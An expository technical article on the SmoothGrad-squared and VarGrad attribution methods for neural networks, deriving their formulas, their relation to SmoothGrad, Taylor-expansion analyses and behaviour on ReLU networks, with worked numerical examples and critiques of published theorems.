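# SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad: magnitude and variance attributions from noisy gradients

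## What SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad compute

SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad estimate how much each part of an input matters to the output of a machine-learning model, usually a neural network. Researchers apply them mostly to image classifiers, where the parts are pixels. Both methods make many copies of the input with random noise added, compute the gradient of the model's output at each copy, and combine the gradients into one number per pixel. SmoothGrad-squared takes the mean of the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. These numbers are never negative, so they don't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the output.

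SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad share a procedure and often produce similar-looking pictures, but they are not interchangeable. A pixel with a strong and perfectly steady influence on the output gets a large value from SmoothGrad-squared and zero from VarGrad.

### The input gradient and the reason for adding noise

A classifier computes one number for each class. The score $f(x)$ is the number we want to explain. For a photograph that a network labels "gazelle", this would normally be the gazelle output. The score can be a probability or a logit, the raw number from which the network computes the probability. The input $x$ is a list of features $x_1, \dots, x_d$. In a colour image, each feature is the red, green or blue value of one pixel.

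The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the score with respect to the features. Its $i$-th entry is

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The size of $g_i(x)$ is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The sign shows whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the score. For example, adding 0.01 to the feature raises the score by about 0.02 if $g_i(x) = 2$ and lowers it by about 0.02 if $g_i(x) = -2$.

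These are facts about the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. They hold everywhere only in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$, where the gradient equals the weight vector $w$ at every input, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) notes. In a neural network, the gradients at two nearly identical images can differ a good deal.

An attribution map assigns each input feature a number meant to show how much the feature matters to the score. The simplest gradient-based map is the input gradient. It is a signed map, which means its entries can be positive or negative. An unsigned map has no negative entries.

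Plain gradient maps of image classifiers tend to have bright pixels scattered over the picture, many of them far from the object. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggested that the derivative of the score may fluctuate sharply over very small distances, so that its value at one exact point is partly an accident. Smilkov and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to an image and followed the partial derivatives for a single pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The two images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially. ReLU units, which are common in these networks, make this unsurprising. A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero, and a network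 with many ReLUs has a gradient with many jumps. Smilkov and colleagues concluded that averaging gradients over a small neighbourhood would be more meaningful than taking the gradient at the point itself.

They presented this as a conjecture and allowed that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case the noisy map would be the faithful one. The question is still unsettled. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the attribution method. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) link the noise to sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels to make predictions. To the extent that they are right, smoothing a map discards some true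 information along with the artifacts.

### From noisy copies to one number per feature

The computation runs as follows for a single input $x$ and a single score.

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Draw $n$ noise vectors $\varepsilon^{(1)}, \dots, \varepsilon^{(n)}$. Every entry of every vector is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Add each vector to $x$, which gives $n$ noisy copies of the input.
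3. Compute the input gradient at each copy. Feature $i$ now has $n$ gradient samples, $g_i(x + \varepsilon^{(1)})$ to $g_i(x + \varepsilon^{(n)})$.
4. For each feature separately, reduce its $n$ samples to one number.

Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a map from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, the original method, worked best on their image network with noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest input values, and that using more than 50 copies changed little. The best noise level varied from image to image. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used 15 copies.

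Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, break methods of this kind into a distribution for perturbing the input, an "explainer" (usually the gradient) and a summary statistic. On that description SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad have the same noise and the same gradients, and everything that separates them happens in step 4. SmoothGrad takes the mean:

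$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i\!\left(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\right).$$

SmoothGrad-squared squares every sample first and averages afterwards:

$$\mathrm{SGSQ}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i\!\left(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\right)^2.$$

VarGrad takes the variance of the samples, which is their average squared distance from their own mean:

$$\mathrm{VG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Big( g_i\!\left(x + \varepsilon^{(k)}\right) - \mathrm{SG}_i(x) \Big)^2.$$

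SmoothGrad is a signed map, because positive and negative samples enter the average with their signs and can cancel. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad are unsigned and in squared units, which matters when comparing the maps. A feature with twice the gradient of its neighbour looks twice as strong in SmoothGrad and four times as strong in SmoothGrad-squared. Taking the square root of a SmoothGrad-squared map puts it back in gradient units without changing the order of the features. Hooker and colleagues write the first two formulas as plain sums, without dividing by $n$, but this constant factor doesn't change the order either.

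The signed mean has an interpretation that the other two statistics lack. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show that with unlimited samples, and under mild conditions on $f$, SmoothGrad is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model whose score at $x$ is the average of $f$ over noisy versions of $x$. They point out that the result fails if one takes absolute values before averaging. VarGrad does not estimate the smoothed model's gradient, although they describe it as doing so. In a linear model, every gradient sample for feature $i$ equals the weight $w_i$, whatever the noise, so SmoothGrad and the smoothed model's gradient both equal $w_i$. SmoothGrad-squared gives $w_i^2$, and VarGrad gives zero, however large the weight, because the samples don't vary.

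### The identity that connects them

One line of algebra ties the three maps together. Fix a feature, write $g^{(k)}$ for its $k$-th gradient sample and $m$ for the mean of its samples, and expand the square in the definition of the variance:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(g^{(k)} - m\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(g^{(k)}\right)^2 - 2m \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g^{(k)} + m^2.$$

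The average in the middle term is $m$ itself, so that term equals $-2m^2$, and the right-hand side reduces to the mean square minus $m^2$. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{SGSQ}_i(x) = \mathrm{SG}_i(x)^2 + \mathrm{VG}_i(x).$$

For each feature, SmoothGrad-squared therefore equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. This is the ordinary relation between a mean square and a variance, and it holds for any network and any noise size. In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) write VarGrad from the start as the mean square minus the squared mean. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, computes it the same way in its source code.

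The equation is exact for any number of copies if all three maps use the same noise draws and the variance divides by $n$. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) divides by $n$, but the formula on the *VarGrad* documentation page of Xplique, another open-source library, divides by $n-1$, as statisticians do when they estimate a population's variance from a sample. In that case, multiplying VarGrad by $(n-1)/n$ makes the equation exact again. With 50 copies, this correction lowers VarGrad by 2%, and it never changes the order of features within a VarGrad map.

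Of the two terms on the right, $\mathrm{SG}_i^2$ is large when the gradient keeps a consistent value across the noisy copies, so that the samples reinforce one another in the average, and $\mathrm{VG}_i$ is large when the gradient changes from copy to copy. SmoothGrad-squared adds the two, so you also need the SmoothGrad or VarGrad map to tell which term made a value high. Averaging the gradients before squaring gives only the first term and leaves out VarGrad.

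### Four features worked through

Suppose a model has four features, A to D, and we compute its gradient at four noisy copies of one input. The samples below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Feature | Gradient samples | SmoothGrad (mean) | SmoothGrad, squared afterwards | VarGrad (variance) | SmoothGrad-squared (mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
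| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

In each row, the last column is the sum of the two before it, as the identity requires. For example, feature D has a mean of 2. Its samples all lie at distance 1 from that mean, so the variance is 1, and the mean square is (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5.

Increasing A raises the score at every copy, and increasing C lowers it by the same amount. SmoothGrad assigns them 2 and −2. SmoothGrad-squared assigns both 4 and VarGrad assigns both 0, so the two features are indistinguishable in either unsigned map, and no later processing of the map can separate them.

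B's samples cancel in the SmoothGrad average, giving zero, the same value that a feature the network ignores completely would get. But at each of the four copies, the score responds to B at least as strongly as to any other feature, upwards at two copies and downwards at the other two. Both unsigned maps reflect these responses and rank B highest, with a value of 9. The unsigned maps omit the signs of A and C, whereas B has no single direction across the copies that a sign could record.

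D and A have the same mean. SmoothGrad-squared scores D at 5 and A at 4, and the difference is D's variance. VarGrad keeps only the variance, so D scores 1 and A scores 0.

SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad both rank B first in this table, then D, then A and C tied. They agree here because A, C and D all have means of size 2, so only the variance separates them. Adding a feature with samples 10, 10, 10, 10 would break the agreement. SmoothGrad-squared would give it 100, far above everything else, while VarGrad would give it 0, the same score as A, C and any feature the network never uses. SmoothGrad-squared gives zero only to features whose gradient was zero at every noisy copy.

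With a sample this small, dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ raises B's VarGrad to 36/3 = 12, which is larger than its mean square of 9. Someone comparing the outputs of two libraries could mistake this for a bug.

### Where the two methods came from

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced VarGrad in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), a short workshop paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference. The paper mainly reported an experiment on explanations of networks with randomised weights, and VarGrad was one of the methods described for it. They called it "a variance analog to SmoothGrad" and gave the formula, but did not argue why the variance of a gradient should indicate importance. They thanked Jaime Smith for the idea in their acknowledgements. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the longer paper that superseded the workshop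 version, repeats the definition in an appendix and cites the earlier paper. Seo and colleagues, who were among the first to analyse VarGrad mathematically, remarked that even the original paper had hardly discussed the method's principle.

SmoothGrad-squared has no founding paper, and the 2017 SmoothGrad paper does not describe it. Hooker and colleagues included it in their comparison of attribution methods and called it "an unpublished variant" of SmoothGrad, although it was already the default setting in SmoothGrad's open-source code. Both SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad came into use as small changes to SmoothGrad, and researchers studied what they measure only afterwards.

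VarGrad is also the name of an unrelated gradient estimator for variational inference, a way of approximating probability distributions. Richter, Boustati and colleagues analysed that estimator in *VarGrad* (2020).

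## What Taylor expansions show about each method

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point by a polynomial built from the function's derivatives at that point. Expanding the input gradient replaces the averages over noisy copies with formulas that contain only the noise level $\sigma$ and derivatives of the score at the original input. For small noise, the leading term for SmoothGrad-squared is the squared gradient. In VarGrad, the gradient cancels, and the leading term depends on second derivatives.

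### The leading terms

Suppose for now that the score is smooth, meaning it has as many continuous derivatives as the argument needs. Its second derivatives form the Hessian matrix, whose entry $H_{ij} = \partial g_i / \partial x_j$ is the rate at which the gradient for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ increases. A diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the score along feature $i$, and an off-diagonal entry is an interaction, in which changing one feature alters the effect of another.

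At a noisy copy $x + \varepsilon$, the gradient for feature $i$ is

$$g_i(x+\varepsilon) = g_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} \frac{\partial^2 g_i}{\partial x_j \partial x_k}\,\varepsilon_j \varepsilon_k + \dots$$

Every derivative on the right is evaluated at $x$, so only the noise varies from copy to copy. Each $\varepsilon_j$ has mean zero and each $\varepsilon_j^2$ has mean $\sigma^2$. The product of two different noise entries also has mean zero, as does any product of an odd number of entries, because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric.

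With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad is the average of this expansion. The $H_{ij}$ terms vanish and half of the second-order terms' diagonal survives:

$$\mathrm{SG}_i = g_i + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 g_i}{\partial x_j^2} + \text{terms of order } \sigma^4.$$

For VarGrad, the constant $g_i$ shifts all the samples equally and has no effect on their variance. The largest part that does vary is $\sum_j H_{ij}\varepsilon_j$, a sum of independent terms with variances $H_{ij}^2\sigma^2$. Therefore

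$$\mathrm{VG}_i = \sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2 + \text{terms of order } \sigma^4.$$

Squaring the expansion before averaging gives SmoothGrad-squared:

$$\mathrm{SGSQ}_i = g_i^2 + \sigma^2 \Big( \sum_j H_{ij}^2 + g_i \sum_j \frac{\partial^2 g_i}{\partial x_j^2} \Big) + \text{terms of order } \sigma^4.$$

The three formulas fit the identity that SmoothGrad-squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, SmoothGrad-squared approaches $g_i^2$ and VarGrad approaches zero for every feature. The VarGrad ranking still has a limit, because VarGrad divided by $\sigma^2$ approaches $\sum_j H_{ij}^2$, the squared length of row $i$ of the Hessian. With very little noise, VarGrad therefore ranks features by how strongly their gradients respond to changes in the inputs, and a feature can rank high purely because it interacts with others.

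The last term in the formula for SmoothGrad-squared can be negative, so adding noise can lower the value. This happens where the gradient peaks. A sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that turns a logit into a probability, is steepest at its midpoint, so every noisy copy of an input at the midpoint has a smaller slope than the input.

VarGrad does not depend on the gradient at $x$, even when the noise is large or the score is not smooth. Adding a linear function $c \cdot x$ to any model's score adds $c_i$ to every gradient sample for feature $i$, which leaves the variance of the samples unchanged. SmoothGrad changes by $c_i$, and SmoothGrad-squared changes by $2c_i\,\mathrm{SG}_i + c_i^2$.

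### An example with five features

Consider the score

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3^2 + x_4 x_5$$

at the input where all five features are zero, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The gradient at a general point is $(3, -3, 2x_3, x_5, x_4)$. The only non-zero entries of the Hessian are $H_{33} = 2$ and $H_{45} = H_{54} = 1$. Because the score is quadratic, the expansion stops after the Hessian terms, and the values below are exact for unlimited copies.

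| Feature | Where it appears in the score | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $3x_1$ | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $-3x_2$ | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | $x_3^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_4$ | $x_4x_5$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $x_5$ | $x_4x_5$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

VarGrad assigns zero attribution to $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two features to which the score responds most strongly. In the extreme case of a linear model, the entire VarGrad map is zero. SmoothGrad-squared ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ first but gives them the same attribution, even though they push the score in opposite directions.

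The other three features have zero gradient at this input. Moving $x_3$ away from zero in either direction raises the score, so its gradient is positive at some noisy copies and negative at others. The gradient for $x_4$ equals $x_5$, so its variance comes entirely from the noise in $x_5$.

These values depend on the chosen noise level, even with the model and input fixed. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the entry for $x_3$ falls from 1 to 0.04 in both unsigned maps, while SmoothGrad-squared still gives 9 to $x_1$ and $x_2$. Above $\sigma = 1.5$, the entry for $x_3$ exceeds 9, so SmoothGrad-squared ranks $x_3$ above the two linear features.

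When the score is quadratic, VarGrad produces the same map for every input, because the Hessian is the same everywhere. One might expect a local explanation to vary more with the input. At $x_3 = 1$, the gradient for $x_3$ is 2 and SmoothGrad-squared rises to 5, but VarGrad stays at 1.

### The theorems of Seo and colleagues

Seo and colleagues extended these expansions to arbitrary order. They assumed that the score has continuous derivatives up to order $l+2$ on a ball containing $x$ and all its noisy copies, and that there are enough copies to replace sample averages with expected values. They also assumed that the score is the output of a squashing function such as softmax, which turns logits into probabilities.

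Under their Theorem 1, SmoothGrad is approximately the input gradient plus a series of its even-order derivatives, each multiplied by the matching power of $\sigma$, plus a bounded remainder. The $\sigma^2$ term is the one derived above. Under Theorem 2, VarGrad is approximately a sum of squared derivatives of the gradient, from first order upwards, with positive weights that depend on $\sigma$, plus three remainder terms. The sum does not include the gradient itself, and its leading term is again $\sigma^2 \sum_j H_{ij}^2$.

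However, the sum in Theorem 2 is incomplete. The variance of a sum is the sum of the terms' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. In their proof in Appendix D, Seo and colleagues correctly show that odd-order and even-order terms have zero covariance, and they put the covariances involving the Taylor remainder in the theorem's remainder terms. But their expansion omits the covariances between different odd orders, such as the first and third, and between different even orders. From the third order on, it also omits some pairs within a single order. These covariances are not generally zero. For a single noise entry $\varepsilon$, the covariance of $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^3$ is $3\sigma^4$.

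A model with one feature shows the error. Let $f(x) = x^2/2 - x^4/4$ and let the input be $x = 0$. The gradient at a noisy copy is $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^3$, whose variance is $\sigma^2 - 6\sigma^4 + 15\sigma^6$. The printed formula gives $\sigma^2 + 15\sigma^6$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the true value is about 0.11 and the formula gives about 0.48. The remainder terms cannot account for the difference, because every derivative of this gradient beyond the third is zero.

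For a general score, the largest omitted term is

$$\sigma^4 \sum_{j,k} H_{ij} \frac{\partial^3 g_i}{\partial x_j \partial x_k^2}.$$

This term is smaller than the leading term when the noise is small, and like all the omitted terms it does not contain $g_i$, so the gradient still drops out of VarGrad. However, additional derivatives can decrease VarGrad's value as well as increase it, because VarGrad is not simply a sum of their squares.

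Seo and colleagues cautiously conjectured from their theorems that a model's higher derivatives may be correlated with attributions that satisfy sensible axioms. They had compared maps from Inception-v3, an image classifier, using 50 copies and a noise level of 0.025. They judged the maps from the two noise-adding methods to be less noisy than plain gradient maps, and those from VarGrad to be especially sparse. They also listed five other attribution methods whose formulas contain no higher derivatives. They reasoned that if VarGrad produces good maps from higher derivatives alone, those derivatives may contain something necessary for explanation.

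The evidence for this conjecture is weak. An attractive map can still misrepresent the model, and the paper does not test any axioms. SmoothGrad, the other method behind the conjecture, contains both the gradient and higher derivatives, so we cannot tell from its maps which of the two is responsible.

Seo and colleagues acknowledged that they could not check their series by computing it, because the number of derivatives grows very rapidly with the order. An image of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 features, so even the second-order derivatives form a Hessian with about 72 billion entries.

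Computing the leading term alone takes much less computation. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* that multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing one gradient. If the entries of a vector $v$ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the average of $(Hv)_i^2$ over many such vectors approaches $\sum_j H_{ij}^2$. On a network with smooth units, one could compare this average with VarGrad divided by $\sigma^2$ to find the noise level at which the small-noise formula becomes inaccurate.

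### Is VarGrad independent of the gradient?

One of the two main claims of the 2018 paper by Seo and colleagues is that "VarGrad is independent of the gradient", and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* repeats it in an appendix as a description of the method. The claim is right if it means that the gradient at the input does not appear in the formula. But Seo and colleagues' stronger claim that "the result of VarGrad is not related to the saliency map", meaning the map of input gradients, does not follow from this.

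A smooth function can have any gradient and any Hessian at a given point, so no general rule recovers VarGrad from the input gradient. In the five-feature example, no feature has a non-zero value in both maps. In a particular model, however, the second derivatives may be closely related to the first, and then the two maps will resemble each other even though their formulas have no quantities in common.

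The simplest such model passes a weighted sum of the features through a smooth curve, $f(x) = s(w \cdot x)$. Logistic regression has this form, with a sigmoid for $s$. The derivatives are

$$g_i = s'\,w_i, \qquad H_{ij} = s''\,w_i w_j,$$

where $s'$ and $s''$ are the first and second derivatives of the curve at $w \cdot x$. Summing the squares along row $i$ of the Hessian gives, to leading order,

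$$\mathrm{VG}_i \approx \sigma^2 (s'')^2\, w_i^2\, \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

Only the factor $w_i^2$ differs between features. The squared gradient is $(s')^2 w_i^2$, so the two maps are proportional and rank the features identically. The rankings also agree at larger noise levels, because every gradient sample is $w_i$ multiplied by a number that all features share.

For example, for a logistic regression with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, an input to which it assigns a probability of 0.9, and $\sigma = 0.1$, the squared gradients are 0.0324, 0.0081 and 0.0020. The leading term of VarGrad is about 3.4% of the squared gradient for each feature, so heatmaps of the two would look the same if each were scaled to its own maximum.

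For this model, the VarGrad map also depends heavily on which score is explained. For the probability, the map is proportional to the squared gradient. For the logit at the same input, it is zero everywhere, because the logit is linear in the features. The squared-gradient map ranks the features the same way for both scores.

Deep classifiers can come close to this situation. Singla and colleagues studied networks with piecewise-linear units and the cross-entropy loss, which for a given class is minus the logarithm of its probability. Within one linear region of the network, they showed, the Hessian of this loss is

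$$W\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\mathsf T}\right)W^{\mathsf T},$$

where $p$ lists the class probabilities and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the logits. They then proved a result for confident predictions with many classes. As the predicted class's probability approaches one, with the remainder spread evenly over a growing number of other classes, the Hessian approaches a matrix of rank one whose direction is parallel to the gradient. Every row of such a matrix is a multiple of the gradient, and the squared length of row $i$ is proportional to $g_i^2$. If the loss is the quantity to explain, the leading term of VarGrad then ranks features as the squared gradient does, just as in the model with a single weighted sum.

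Their experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 classifier fits the theorem. Explanations that used the Hessian nearly matched those that used only the gradient when the network was confident, and differed when it was not. They designed these explanations themselves, so the result is only indirect evidence about VarGrad, but it suggests that how closely VarGrad resembles the squared gradient depends on the network's confidence on each image.

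Hooker and colleagues found a different resemblance, between VarGrad and SmoothGrad-squared, both of which appeared to pick out whole objects in their experiments. They attributed this to the mean of the gradient samples being much smaller than the mean of their squares for many images. Strictly, the relevant comparison is between the mean square and the square of the mean, because the variance is the difference between them. Where the square of the mean is negligible relative to the mean square, the two maps nearly coincide.

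In the small-noise formulas, SmoothGrad-squared is close to $g_i^2$, and VarGrad is far below it wherever the gradient is not close to zero. Noise large enough to make the two maps coincide is probably too large for the leading terms to be accurate. At such noise levels, the lack of a $g_i^2$ term in VarGrad's expansion around $x$ is little guide to how the finished maps compare.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

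The 2018 paper's other main claim contradicts Smilkov and colleagues' explanation of their method. They had proposed SmoothGrad as an approximation to smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces the gradient at each point with a weighted average of the gradients around it. Seo and colleagues objected that the series in Theorem 1 contains only the original gradient and higher derivatives, with no term corresponding to a smoothing effect. They concluded that SmoothGrad "does not make gradient of score function smooth".

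But those higher derivatives are the smoothing. Write $\Delta g_i$ for the sum $\sum_j \partial^2 g_i/\partial x_j^2$. Collecting the terms of Theorem 1 by powers of $\sigma$ gives

$$g_i + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta g_i + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\right)^2 \Delta(\Delta g_i) + \dots,$$

which is the Taylor series of $g_i$ convolved with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$. At the top of a narrow peak in the gradient, $\Delta g_i$ is negative and the second term pulls the value down. At the bottom of a dip, it is positive and pulls the value up.

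An oscillating gradient shows how the terms of the series combine to smooth it. If $g(x) = \cos(kx)$ for a single feature, each application of $\Delta$ multiplies it by $-k^2$, and the series sums to $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}\cos(kx)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a slow wave with $k = 1$ keeps 88% of its amplitude, while a fast one with $k = 10$ keeps less than 0.001%.

Mehrpanah and colleagues reached the same result through Fourier analysis, which decomposes a function into waves. Taking a gradient amplifies the high-frequency waves in the score, and averaging over noisy inputs suppresses them. This holds for the signed mean, but their companion formula for SmoothGrad-squared cannot be right as printed. Its right-hand side does not depend on the input, so it would assign the same map to every image.

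Two other papers derive limits on how abruptly a SmoothGrad map can change as the input moves. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value, moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the map by at most $2Fr/\sigma^2$. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit of $Gr/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the largest gradient.

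The constant in this second limit is too small. For $f(x) = |x|$, the largest gradient is 1, but the SmoothGrad value changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ near zero, above the stated maximum of $0.5/\sigma$. Replacing $Gr/(2\sigma)$ with $Gr/\sigma$ corrects the limit. With either constant, more noise makes the limit tighter. The plain gradient of $|x|$ has no such limit because it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, while SmoothGrad changes continuously between those values.

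Whether smoothing makes a map more faithful to the network is a separate matter. Theorem 1 gives no reason to doubt that SmoothGrad smooths.

### Networks without second derivatives

All the expansions above assume a smooth score, but researchers apply these methods to many networks whose scores are not smooth. In a ReLU network, each logit is a piecewise linear function of the input. Its gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The small-noise formula therefore gives a VarGrad map of zeros at almost every input, but the real map is not zero when the noise moves some copies of the input across a boundary where the gradient changes.

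Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) note in *SmoothHess* that averaging a ReLU network's Hessian over the noisy copies still gives zero, since almost every copy lands inside a linear region. Smoothing the network before differentiating gives a different result. The network convolved with a Gaussian has derivatives of every order, and Torop and colleagues estimate its Hessian from the original network's gradients at noisy inputs. This estimate includes the change in slope at the region boundaries, which the pointwise Hessian misses.

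The squashing function that Seo and colleagues assumed partly solves the problem. A softmax probability curves even where the logits are linear, so its Hessian is generally not zero inside a region. With two classes, the probability within a region is a sigmoid of a weighted sum, as in the logistic example. But this curvature comes from the softmax alone. When the noise moves a copy across a boundary, the theorems' assumption of continuous derivatives fails for the probability as well.

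Seo and colleagues conceded in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise continuously differentiable. They defended using Taylor expansions on the grounds that neural networks can approximate any smooth function and that other researchers had already used Taylor's theorem to study noise in networks.

The theorems assume that a given trained network is close to a smooth function, in its derivatives as well as its output. The approximation results do not justify this assumption, because they guarantee only that for a given smooth function there is a network close to it.

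A network can approximate $x^2$ with straight segments that join points on the curve spaced 0.01 apart in $x$. Its output is always within 0.000025 of the true value, but its second derivative is zero almost everywhere instead of 2. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise spans many segments, and VarGrad is close to 1, as it would be for the true curve. With $\sigma = 0.0001$, nearly all noisy copies of a typical input stay on one segment, and VarGrad is zero.

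So the footnote's defence can work when the noise covers many linear regions and the slopes across those regions follow a smooth trend. Trained image classifiers may not meet the second condition, since Smilkov and colleagues found sharp fluctuations at a single pixel.

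## What the methods measure when the noise is not small

The Taylor expansions apply when the noise is small. For a few simple scores, including a single ReLU unit and a sine wave, the averages over noisy copies have exact formulas at every noise level. Some of these scores, such as the ReLU unit, have kinks, where the expansions fail.

### A single ReLU unit

Let the score be $f(x) = \max(0, w \cdot x)$. The gradient is $w$ where $w \cdot x$ is positive and zero where it is negative, with a jump at the boundary $w \cdot x = 0$. Adding noise to the input adds a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$ to $w \cdot x$. A noisy copy therefore activates the unit with probability

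$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot x}{\sigma \lVert w \rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below $z$. Since $w \cdot x / \lVert w \rVert$ is the distance from the input to the boundary, $p$ depends only on that distance measured in units of $\sigma$, and on the side the input lies on.

Each gradient sample for feature $i$ equals $w_i$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. With unlimited copies,

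$$\mathrm{SG}_i = w_i\,p, \qquad \mathrm{SGSQ}_i = w_i^2\,p, \qquad \mathrm{VG}_i = w_i^2\,p(1-p).$$

For $w = (3, -1)$, the two features get these values:

| Position of the input | $p$ | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the boundary | 0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 4.5, 0.5 | 2.25, 0.25 |
| 2.33σ into the active side | 0.99 | 2.97, −0.99 | 8.91, 0.99 | 0.089, 0.0099 |
| 2.33σ into the inactive side | 0.01 | 0.03, −0.01 | 0.09, 0.01 | 0.089, 0.0099 |

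At $p = 0.99$ the unit behaves almost like a linear model. SmoothGrad-squared is close to the squared weights, 9 and 1, while VarGrad is only 4% of its value on the boundary. VarGrad is the same in the last two rows, although the score responds strongly to the features in one and hardly at all in the other, because VarGrad depends on how close the input is to the jump and how large the jump is.

On the boundary, half the noisy copies activate the unit however small $\sigma$ is, so VarGrad stays at $w_i^2/4$. Anywhere else, VarGrad vanishes faster than any power of $\sigma$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, so every coefficient of its series in powers of $\sigma$ is zero.

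The same calculation works for any two neighbouring linear regions of a network. If the gradient is $a$ in one region and $b$ in the other, and a fraction $p$ of the copies lands in the first and the rest in the second, then

$$\mathrm{VG}_i = p(1-p)\,(a_i - b_i)^2.$$

VarGrad gives zero to a feature whose gradient is large but equal on both sides of the boundary. The score does not jump at the boundary, so $a$ and $b$ can differ only in the direction perpendicular to it. Near a single boundary, VarGrad therefore ranks features by how directly they move the input towards or away from that boundary.

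With one ReLU unit, all three maps give the same ranking of features by magnitude. With two units, the rankings can differ. For $f(x) = \max(0, 3x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 3\sigma$ and $x_2 = 0$, SmoothGrad-squared gives 8.99 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$. VarGrad gives 0.012 to $x_1$ and 0.25 to $x_2$, because nearly all noisy copies of the input leave the first unit active, while half of them switch the second one off.

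### Are the unsigned maps gradients of a smoothed model?

Sarpong and Commey state that SmoothGrad is the gradient of a smoothed model as long as the score is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial, conditions that ReLU networks meet. They add that averaging absolute gradients breaks this result and that VarGrad estimates such a gradient.

The ReLU unit is a convenient test of both statements. A list of functions can be the gradient of a function only if the derivative of entry $i$ with respect to $x_j$ always equals the derivative of entry $j$ with respect to $x_i$. Write $p'$ for the derivative of $p$ with respect to $w \cdot x$. For SmoothGrad, both derivatives are $w_i w_j p'$, so the condition holds. For SmoothGrad-squared with $w = (3, -1)$, the derivative of the first entry with respect to $x_2$ is $-9p'$, but the derivative of the second with respect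 to $x_1$ is $3p'$. VarGrad has the same mismatch, with $p(1-p)$ in place of $p$. So neither SmoothGrad-squared nor VarGrad is the gradient of any function, including a smoothed model.

The absolute version fails too, because $-3p'$ and $3p'$ are not equal. But if the weights were 3 and 1, taking absolute values would change nothing, and the average would still be a gradient. Sarpong and Commey's rule for absolute values therefore has an exception for scores that never decrease in any feature.

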